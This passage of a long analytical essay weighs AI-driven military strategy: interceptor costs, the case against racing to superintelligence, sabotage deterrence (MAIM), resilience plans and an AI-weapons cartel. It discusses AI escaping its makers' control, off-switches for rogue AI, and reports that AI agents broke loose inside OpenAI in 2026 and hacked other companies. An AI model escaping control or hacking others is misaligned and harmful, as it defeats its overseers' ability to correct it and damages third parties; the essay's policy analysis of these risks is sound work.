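Real interceptors also miss. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale gives current American ones a 55 percent chance of success. If 20 warheads survive a first strike and the attackers want less than a 1 percent chance that any of them gets through, they need ten interceptors per warhead, even if every miss is independent. At 100,000 dollars each, ten interceptors cost as much as the missile in Pimpale's example, and many missiles carry several warheads. Better guidance that raised the hit rate to 90 percent would cut the number needed per warhead from ten to four. The attackers also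 need interceptors only for the warheads they expect to survive, which is why Pimpale considers a defence against an intact arsenal implausible but thinks one against a few dozen warheads could work.

### From cheaper design to cheaper hardware

AI that does an engineer's thinking does not automatically make metal, fuel or concrete cheaper. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to examine this. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. He expects AI to do most of that work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the product, including materials, technicians' wages and some office work.

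If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still pay that last 31 to 51 percent, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To save tenfold, they would also have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. The hundredfold saving in the interceptor example would require a cut of about 97 or 98 percent. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time or money.

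Pimpale's best answer is that the prices of the parts a company buys also include other companies' design costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, spread over few units. Military products also cost more because of paperwork and security clearances. Such savings could push the total well below what the two companies' accounts suggest, but Pimpale doesn't show that they would reduce it by a factor of 100.

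Pimpale's longer essay forecasts that the price of an American ground-based interceptor could fall from 70 million dollars to about 3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for a quarter of the current price, so AI would account for only about a sixfold reduction. Each interceptor also needs a silo, which costs about 21 million dollars, mostly for manual labour and materials. If the silo's cost stayed the same, the combined price would fall from 91 million dollars to 24 million, which is less than a fourfold reduction. Pimpale suggests putting several interceptors in each silo to spread its cost.

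Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which need no silos, would cost about $20 billion, half of it for launch. This assumes that launch prices fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. At today's launch prices, and with an inflation-adjusted 1988 estimate of the interceptors' cost, the same fleet would cost roughly $250 billion to $300 billion. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so a superpower could perhaps afford even the higher figure over several years.

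The larger problem for the fleet is stopping many missiles launched from the same place. Orbiting interceptors are spread around the globe, and only those nearby can reach a missile as it takes off. Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten launched from the same place takes 100,000. At his prices, each extra missile fired from that place would force the shield's owner to spend another 2 billion dollars. The defender would again have to outspend the attacker, this time by far more than ten to one. A single submarine may carry 10 to 20 missiles and can fire about one a minute. Pimpale calls such salvos the critical weakness of the design, and relies on still more satellites and cheap ground-based interceptors to counter them.

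He also allows three to five years for construction, which would depend on manufacturing know-how that AI may not have. He accepts that nobody could hide so many interceptors, so the rival would have years to respond. However, his argument does not account for progress in robotics, and his AI systems are not necessarily superintelligent. Machines that could both design weapons and run factories might avoid many of these limits.

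Pimpale also thinks new technology could weaken the restraint Winter-Levy finds in American history. A 1986 study estimated that an attack on American missile silos would kill between 2 and 15 million people through fallout alone. A warhead landing within 10 or 15 metres of a silo could destroy it with a much smaller explosion. Pimpale guesses that an entire first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people, a toll some leaders might find acceptable.

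### The case against racing

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as he assumes, then trying to build it first is extremely dangerous for the country that tries.

The immediate danger is war. A rival that understood the project would see it as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and so to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the leading country could avoid this risk in only three situations: its rivals don't grasp what is at stake, they don't know how advanced the project is, or they think they can win. But a country races because it believes its rivals grasp the stakes, and a project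 needing huge data centres would be hard to hide. If the rivals expect to win, the race must be close, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because the leader gains little if rivals can steal the AI, but they have more reason to attack if they can't.

A country that got through the race without a war could still lose control of its AI. An AI able to defeat every other army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it stopped obeying them. It would also have to improve very fast to give anyone a decisive advantage, and that speed would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman warn that an American victory could therefore destroy the democracy Americans had raced to protect.

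They give an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if they did not. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will choose the 10 percent risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 percent would change their choice.

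In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion but also question the premise, because a lead may need to be very large to be decisive. A country at "capability level 30" might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and rivals who steal or imitate the leader's AI may never fall that far behind. They also argue that making AI obey would not stop preventive wars, deliberate misuse or a gradual transfer of power to machines, and that racing would leave governments less time to deal with any of these.

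Both pairs of writers assign numerical payoffs to racing and holding back. The table compares their payoffs with those that *Against racing to AGI* attributes to supporters of racing. The last row, calculated from the payoffs, shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its better choice.

| Outcome for one country | Supporters of racing | *Against racing to AGI* | Katzke and Futerman |
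|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed | racing is always better | 33% | 11% |

With the first set of numbers, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. With the other two, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections need not be perfect, because a government that was only 12 percent sure of its rival's restraint would have reason to cooperate.

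This conclusion depends on the payoff assigned to losing the race. Katzke and Futerman score losing only one point below the outcome in which both countries race. If a government expected losing to mean conquest and scored it at −90, it would need to be about 92 percent confident that its rival would hold back before it did the same. It might then demand inspections that no rival would accept. Supporters of racing can also reject the payoff for racing alone, since a government that believes it can control its AI may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint.

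Aschenbrenner makes the main argument against a treaty. He points out that American and Soviet arms control in the 1980s left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would have the same flaw if a lead of a few months were decisive. Katzke and Futerman answer that satellites can detect very large data centres, though they concede that more efficient or widely distributed training would make cheating harder to detect.

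Aschenbrenner would prefer the democracies to keep a lead of about two years. They could spend part of it on safety, and once they were certain to win, they could offer to share the benefits of AI with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on dangerous technology. But a two-year lead is also what would most frighten a rival, and he acknowledges that countries would have a strong incentive to disable one another's AI before one of them gained a permanent advantage. His promise of non-interference also faces the commitment problem, because nobody could enforce it against a country that had become unbeatable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls breaking such a promise "trampling", meaning the use of a decisive advantage to destroy another country's independence. A government that feared being trampled might be willing to risk nuclear war to prevent it.

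Another objection to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is that a rival may race whatever anyone else does. In that case most of the danger exists anyway, and a country that holds back only makes its own defeat more likely. They reply that no government can be certain of this, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They take no position on what a government should do if it were certain. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. That evidence can go out of date quickly, and a government that waits for proof that its rival is racing may find out too late to catch up.

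## The view that rivals can deter each other by threatening AI projects

A country that is losing the AI race could also try to stop the leader's project. It would have to act before the race ended, because it might be unable to resist afterwards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to use the threat of such action as a deterrent. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each country refrains from seeking AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

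### Why sabotage might deter a race

Suppose a government learns that its rival is about to build a superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival may invent weapons faster than anyone can counter them, and nobody can hold it to a promise not to use them. If the rival loses control, the AI may harm every country. Either outcome endangers the government's survival, so it has a reason to stop the project even if it trusts the rival's engineers to keep control.

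In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect both dangers to be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming, and people would have little chance to check the work. Events in 2026 made loss of control easier to take seriously. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. Those agents threatened no country's survival, but they escaped the control of a leading developer.

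Hendrycks and Khoja also think that wrecking such a project is easier than protecting it. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would slow a country down in the race.

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report with that finding, which circulated inside the Trump White House. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that AI data centres depend on some parts made in China. Spying on a data centre is easier than stopping its work, but the same access may help with both.

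The threat of sabotage deters the leading country only if it thinks sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a successful bid for dominance would gain it G, a sabotaged bid would leave it L worse off than holding back, and it thinks sabotage would succeed with probability s. The bid is worth making only if s is below G / (G + L). The same formula applies to a nuclear attack that risks retaliation, but nuclear retaliation would be so destructive that even a 1 percent chance of it can deter. Losing an AI project is a far smaller loss, so sabotage must be much more likely to succeed. If G is nine times L, rivals must convince the leader that sabotage has at least a 90 percent chance of working.

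### The escalation ladder and the proposed safeguards

The threat grows in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, which governments already do. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

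Supporters of MAIM propose several ways to keep a minor clash from becoming a war. One is for governments to agree on thresholds, so that everyone knows which projects would provoke sabotage. The main example of such a project is an intelligence recursion run by thousands of AI systems.

Companies would also build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. Many existing data centres are in places where an attack would be far more dangerous. Balents, a foreign affairs specialist who used to work for the State Department, counts more than 300 in northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. American commanders could easily mistake a strike there for the start of a larger attack.

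Inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, would check what the data centres were doing, so that governments depended less on spies. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this is circular. A government is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when a rival has crossed the line. He thinks governments could escape this problem only by threatening other targets until their rivals let inspectors in, which amounts to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful because they expect states to prefer mutual inspection to an all-out race.

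A joint off-switch would let rivals stop a dangerous system without attacking anything. Engineers would have to build it in, because governments cannot count on cutting off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough even in their own country. Backup generators and batteries are another obstacle. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

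Oddly, this strategy requires countries to leave their own AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. One resulting policy would be to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch a project and disrupt it without missiles. But the same weaknesses would help criminals and terrorists steal the AI, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from such groups.

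### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can ruin the other even after suffering a first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD effective. They think MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. The table summarises their comparison and adds a row at the top for timing.

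| Feature | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the response comes | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | AI progress beyond some disputed point |
| Warning | Incoming missiles are easy to see | Countries may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves |
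| Ability to respond | Very likely to survive a first strike | Unclear, because advanced AI might defeat it |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain ruin | The project may recover or move elsewhere |
| Control | Weapons do not launch themselves | AI may act against its makers' wishes |
| Shared understanding | Strong | Few governments have accepted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it relies on acting first. If a country means to sabotage a rival's project beforehand, it does not need forces that can survive an attack. The risk of sabotage can also deter a country even if it would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

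Iran is a weak precedent for a contest between the United States and China because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The point about attribution is also hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an early attack can show a rival it has crossed a line, but the victim of an anonymous attack would not know whose line it had crossed or how to satisfy that country, and might even blame the wrong one.

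Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." He argues that nuclear peace depended on striking first being futile, while MAIM makes striking first the official policy. McNamara could welcome Soviet missiles he couldn't destroy, but under MAIM his successors would have to worry about any Chinese data centre they couldn't destroy. Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise restraint and make their AI systems harder to attack.

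Unlike a nuclear first strike, sabotage leaves the victim's nuclear weapons intact. This helps MAIM, because the victim has no need to fire them for fear of losing them. But it also leaves the victim able to punish the saboteur, which may deter the sabotage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

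### Delaney's three claims

Objections to MAIM are easier to compare if one knows which part of the argument they attack. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides it into three claims. He assumes that the United States is in the lead and that China is the rival, though the roles could be reversed:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence.
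- If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months.
- If China does this, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each conditional on the earlier ones. Multiplying them gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it would slow AI development as the theory predicts. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an argument can be unlikely overall even when each step is more likely than not. He treats whether governments should want MAIM to work as a separate question. Someone who thinks superintelligence can't be made safe without a long pause might accept more risk of war than someone whose greatest fear is nuclear winter.

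### Whether China would feel threatened enough

There are several objections to the claim that China will expect to lose its power. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Fearon argues that China's nuclear weapons might also keep it safe. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute power.

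Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. They add that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that a government cannot base its security on hoping that they are all wrong. A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing the leader's AI also counts as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap that frightens the rival.

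If Fearon and Mazarr are right, MAIM is mostly unnecessary. But Chinese leaders might disagree with them, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. Chinese leaders could also make the opposite mistake. Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in America doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could fail to see the danger until it is too late to threaten AI projects.

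### Whether China would carry out the threat

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project also needs the means to do it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that the most advanced projects are concentrated and fragile. They disagree partly over whether China would need to stop one enormous project, which might depend on a few sites, or the whole American AI industry, which depends on a great many. A leading country that expected an attack could also spread its work across more sites.

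China would also need to decide when to act. Critics compare this to slicing a salami, because the leading country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. If engineers hand over the remaining work a little at a time, nobody may know what day a recursion began.

Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they argue that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney argues that the risk of a NATO country shooting down one of its jets restrains Russia, even though Russia does not know exactly what would trigger this. But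 these cases involve events that everyone would notice, such as a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace, whereas a research project that goes from 95 percent automated to fully automated may look the same from outside.

Fear of escalation might also stop China from attacking an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even a fairly mild form of attack could be extremely dangerous. A missile attack on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that better security might make missiles the only option that works. A government might then fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that it held a dangerous project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

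Hendrycks and Khoja attribute most of these dangers to the race itself. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments with or without MAIM, and that a country such as Russia might start a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' AI. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the fear, but keeping data centres exposed and having officers plan attacks on them adds some risk of its own. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether MAIM or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in nuclear war.

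Custom is another obstacle, because governments treat training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. The RAND authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes an attempt to dominate the world. They expect attitudes to change, as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iran's bombing of Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 has already made attacks on data centres less unthinkable. But neither of those countries has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war with the United States.

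Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, they think leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the Americans did over Cuba in 1962.

### Whether the United States would back down

Fearon compares a crisis to an auction, which gives one reason to expect the United States to give way. Chinese leaders would be defending their country's independence, while American leaders would be risking nuclear war only for dominance. Delaney similarly thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China.

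The balance changes if American leaders believe China would use the pause to overtake them, because their independence would then be at stake. Delaney expects China to accept limits on its AI in return, since a government frightened enough to attack would probably want both sides to slow down. Even so, politicians might present any agreement made under threat as surrender.

The RAND commentary raises the harder problem that a country halting its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, L in the earlier formula is close to zero, and even a 99 percent chance of sabotage would not deter a determined leader, which would lose almost nothing by trying.

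Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against such a country. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as a recursion. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, other governments would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps." They don't say what those steps would be. Wider attacks would raise L, but they would threaten the whole country rather than one project. MIRI's Abecassis thinks that kind of punishment is much more likely to escalate than a threat only to make the project fail.

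Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay AI projects. Developers can restore a copy of their AI saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted AI development. A few war games are weak evidence about a real conflict, though they do involve people trying to win.

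MAIM may only be able to delay dangerous AI projects. Better chips and more efficient methods would keep spreading through ordinary research, so these projects would eventually need less hardware and fewer large buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM hold for some years, until governments agree on something that inspectors can verify. The delay would also give researchers time to make AI safer. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that governments might use that time to train AI systems to fight each other, which could encourage the systems to seek power.

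The leader might also become too strong to sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block the attack. If that country were the United States, it would have no reason to back down, whatever China had threatened. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks the transition could happen too fast for anyone to notice and respond. If he is right, governments would have to act on earlier signs, such as the building of very large data centres or chip factories, and so give up many ordinary uses of AI. Even the slower timetable helps only if rivals can see what is happening, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes this as harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge.

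### Acting before anyone knows what the project would produce

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds, so it may be aimed at a weapon that nobody has built or even imagined. In 1962 President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites in Cuba. A Chinese leader might have photographs of an American data centre, but they would not show what the AI inside was going to invent.

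Suppose an attack on the data centre carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, and China's leaders think war and American domination equally bad. If the attack would stop the project for good, it is worth the risk when the chance of domination is above 10 percent. If the attack would only halve that chance, it is worth the risk when the chance is above 20 percent. Advisers could use past crises to argue about the risk of war. But part of the chance of domination comes from inventions that nobody has listed, and advisers have no record from which to estimate that part. One adviser might put the chance of domination at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, and neither could prove the other wrong.

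Drawing the line at automated research is a sensible response to this problem. Governments would not have to name every dangerous invention if they agreed to stop the activity that might produce them. But the same line would also block useful inventions, because automated research that would produce new medicines might look no different from research that would produce a way to disarm China.

A successful attack would also destroy the evidence of whether it had been necessary. The Americans could insist that they had been building a harmless research tool, and the Chinese could not disprove it. Neither government would learn much about which future projects would justify an attack. The unknown inventions might also include defences against sabotage, so China would not know how long its threat would remain effective.

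Punishing a country after it breaks an agreement would avoid some of this guesswork. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that governments publicly agree to make anyone who breaks a deal on superintelligence lose more than they gained. No government could enforce this against a country with a strategic monopoly. Manheim answers that the new superintelligence would also learn from the agreement what it ought to put right. That would work only if the AI cared about the agreement and its developers could not overrule the AI.

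## The view that resilience and reassurance are safer than threats

Governments could try to make attacks on their AI projects pointless and give rivals less reason to attack, instead of threatening each other's projects. Mazarr, the RAND strategist who criticised MAIM, calls his version of this idea Resilient Equilibrium and models it on the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War.

### The four elements of Resilient Equilibrium

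The United States and China would begin by formally promising not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would make the promise part of its official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate other countries. The two governments could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Because the two countries trust each other too little, Mazarr does not expect promises to achieve much by themselves, but he thinks they could lead to further agreements.

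He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere. He expects this intelligence to become more important than intelligence about foreign armed forces. The work would include watching for AI systems that escape control, working out who was behind an attack, and tracking which AI abilities are improving fastest.

Meanwhile, the country would keep investing in building better AI models and in using AI across the economy, so that it never fell far behind. Mazarr thinks a government that has kept up is less likely to do something desperate.

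The most important element is resilience. Companies and the government would hide and disperse parts of the AI industry, defend them against missiles and hackers, and build in spare capacity. They would also protect power grids and other critical infrastructure, greatly improve cybersecurity, and prepare to keep working with damaged systems. Mazarr wants this resilience to deter attack, as nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike did in the Cold War. A country considering an attack with superintelligence would know that its victim could still hit back in many ways.

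### Why the plan needs gradual progress

In his plan, Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and by several technical routes. He thinks researchers will need methods beyond those behind today's language models. Even a brilliant AI's discoveries would need testing, and factories would take years to turn them into products. He also thinks some subjects, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex and random for much greater intelligence to produce proportionally better results.

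If so, no country will suddenly become helpless. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as a man-made pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these, but better hospitals and cybersecurity would help.

The point about factories is the most convincing, because a weapon has to be built before it can sink a submarine. The point that an AI's abilities may be uneven is less reassuring. An AI that was mediocre at biology and politics but superb at finding submarines would endanger Britain, whose own nuclear weapons are all carried on submarines. It would endanger Russia or the United States much less, because an attacker would also have to deal with their land-based missiles and bombers. If AI gained the abilities needed to counter each of these forces years apart, the threatened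 country would have time to respond to each one.

Gradual progress might not keep the two countries level either. A RAND report describes two views of a lead in AGI. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, and the only question is how long this takes. On the other, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader entrench its position permanently. Resilient Equilibrium depends on something like the first view.

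Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He argues that this advantage will matter more as AI improves, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments, and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. The gap could therefore widen steadily without a sudden breakthrough. American leaders might feel safe while Chinese leaders became more frightened every year, even though both governments were following Mazarr's advice to keep investing.

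### AGI Rideout

Two other RAND researchers, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, propose a strategy meant to work however AI progress unfolds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to get the United States through the transition without a disaster and with as many choices as possible left afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

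The strategy would make the American AI industry harder to cripple, which would discourage attacks meant to stop its progress. It would also quickly develop answers to a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the rival would be less tempted to use them while it was ahead. An anonymous blog critique, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), lists the protective measures as hardening, dispersing and duplicating infrastructure, and protecting key people. It also describes two proposed government bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for threatening military uses of AI abroad.

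Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and the name recalls one of them. Nuclear planners say that a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it would survive to retaliate. A country with such a force does not have to act immediately on a warning of attack, which matters because the warning may be false. Similarly, a country whose AI industry could survive sabotage would not have to treat every suspicious failure as the start of a war.

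The anonymous critic sees a contradiction in the plan, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a government could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet rely on intelligence agencies to notice dangerous applications early. But these are different tasks, because a country has to lay a network of submarine sensors at sea, where somebody may see its ships, while it can make progress towards AGI entirely inside a data centre. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which may leave no trace until someone uses them.

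### Denial, punishment and inducement

In a 2025 chapter from Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorted the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into denial, punishment and positive inducement (making peace more attractive). AGI Rideout relies mainly on denial. Resilient Equilibrium combines denial with retaliation and promises of restraint.

Denial has the advantage that nobody has to believe a threat, because the defences are already there. But the defender pays for them in advance, and an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. Mueller adds that denial works badly against cheap attacks. If stopping a rival's project is worth G to a government, an attempt costs C, and the chance of success is p, the attempt is worthwhile when

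p > C / G.

Suppose G is 1,000. If C is 500 for a missile attack, counting the risk of war, defences that keep its chance of success below 50 percent are enough to deter it. If C is only 1 for an untraceable cyberattack, the defences have to keep its chance of success below 0.1 percent. Being able to trace attacks would raise C, and Mueller regards it as clearly desirable because it threatens nobody.

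A threat of punishment is more believable for a large attack than for a small one. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and the American nuclear arsenal would discourage anyone from trying. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI projects might not deter a country that was losing the race. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player may gladly give up a rook to take a queen. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and such a threat is hard to believe as a response to minor sabotage.

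Positive inducements matter because a government may attack if peace looks even worse than war, as Japan's did in 1941. Mueller suggests joint AI development, more openness about American intentions, or even deliberately leaving American AI projects vulnerable. He thinks inducements work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military, though AI companies have an incentive to do so when seeking investors.

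Some of these methods conflict, since a project cannot be both well protected and easy enough to destroy to reassure rivals. Unlike Mazarr, the scenario in AI 2040's *Plan A* accepts vulnerability. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction." This arrangement might reassure a rival more than a promise would, but it would give up much of the protection against a sudden attack that Mazarr wants.

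### Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, want to reduce suspicion by making military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They think ordinary arms control cannot work because AI is in a "dead zone." Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors would have to study the software closely. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets that no government wants to share. Nuclear energy is easier to inspect because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's non-nuclear weapons.

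Their historical example is the long-range rocket. In the early 1960s, countries deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos in remote places, while space launchers still stood above ground and used liquid fuel. Policymakers wanted to protect the missiles, and civilian space authorities wanted to lift heavier cargo, but these choices also made it easy to tell which rockets were weapons.

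Vaynman and Volpe think governments could do the same for AI on purpose. A cartel of the leading states and companies would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware, or keep a record of its reasoning that people could check. Members would audit one another and supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

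AI companies might join the cartel for fear of losing business. American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were left out of the markets that the Chemical Weapons Convention regulated. AI companies that stayed outside the cartel could similarly lose military customers.

A watermark only works if the owner applies it. A country could mark its official weapons and keep unmarked ones in reserve, or convert civilian drones when a war began. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect AI to cut some conversions from months to hours. The scheme also does little about research, where a superintelligence would pose the greatest danger to nuclear deterrence. A laboratory could use the same AI to design batteries and to develop a way to track missile trucks, and there would be no weapon to mark until much later.

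They acknowledge that their cartel would work only if cheating brought no more than a limited advantage, nobody could keep it secret for long, and the first country to reach AGI did not gain a massive ability to eliminate its rivals. If that last condition held, nuclear deterrence would already be fairly safe. The cartel might still prevent many smaller misunderstandings, but it could not preserve deterrence against a country with a decisive lead.

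### What promises and protection can do

A promise not to attack is even harder to check than a limit on weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether officers are planning to sabotage a data centre. Gathering more intelligence, as Mazarr recommends, makes this problem worse. An American agency that broke into a Chinese laboratory's network to see what its researchers were building could use the same access to wreck their work. If Chinese engineers discovered the break-in, they could not be sure whether the Americans had intended to spy or to sabotage.

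The country that was behind would also give up more under this promise. China would give up its best chance of stopping an American superintelligence. In return, the Americans would promise not to attack projects that they might have no need to attack, and to use their own AI with restraint, though nobody could enforce that restraint once they were far ahead. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. Such restraint would address what China would actually fear, but it would require a much more demanding agreement, and each side would want evidence that the other was keeping it.

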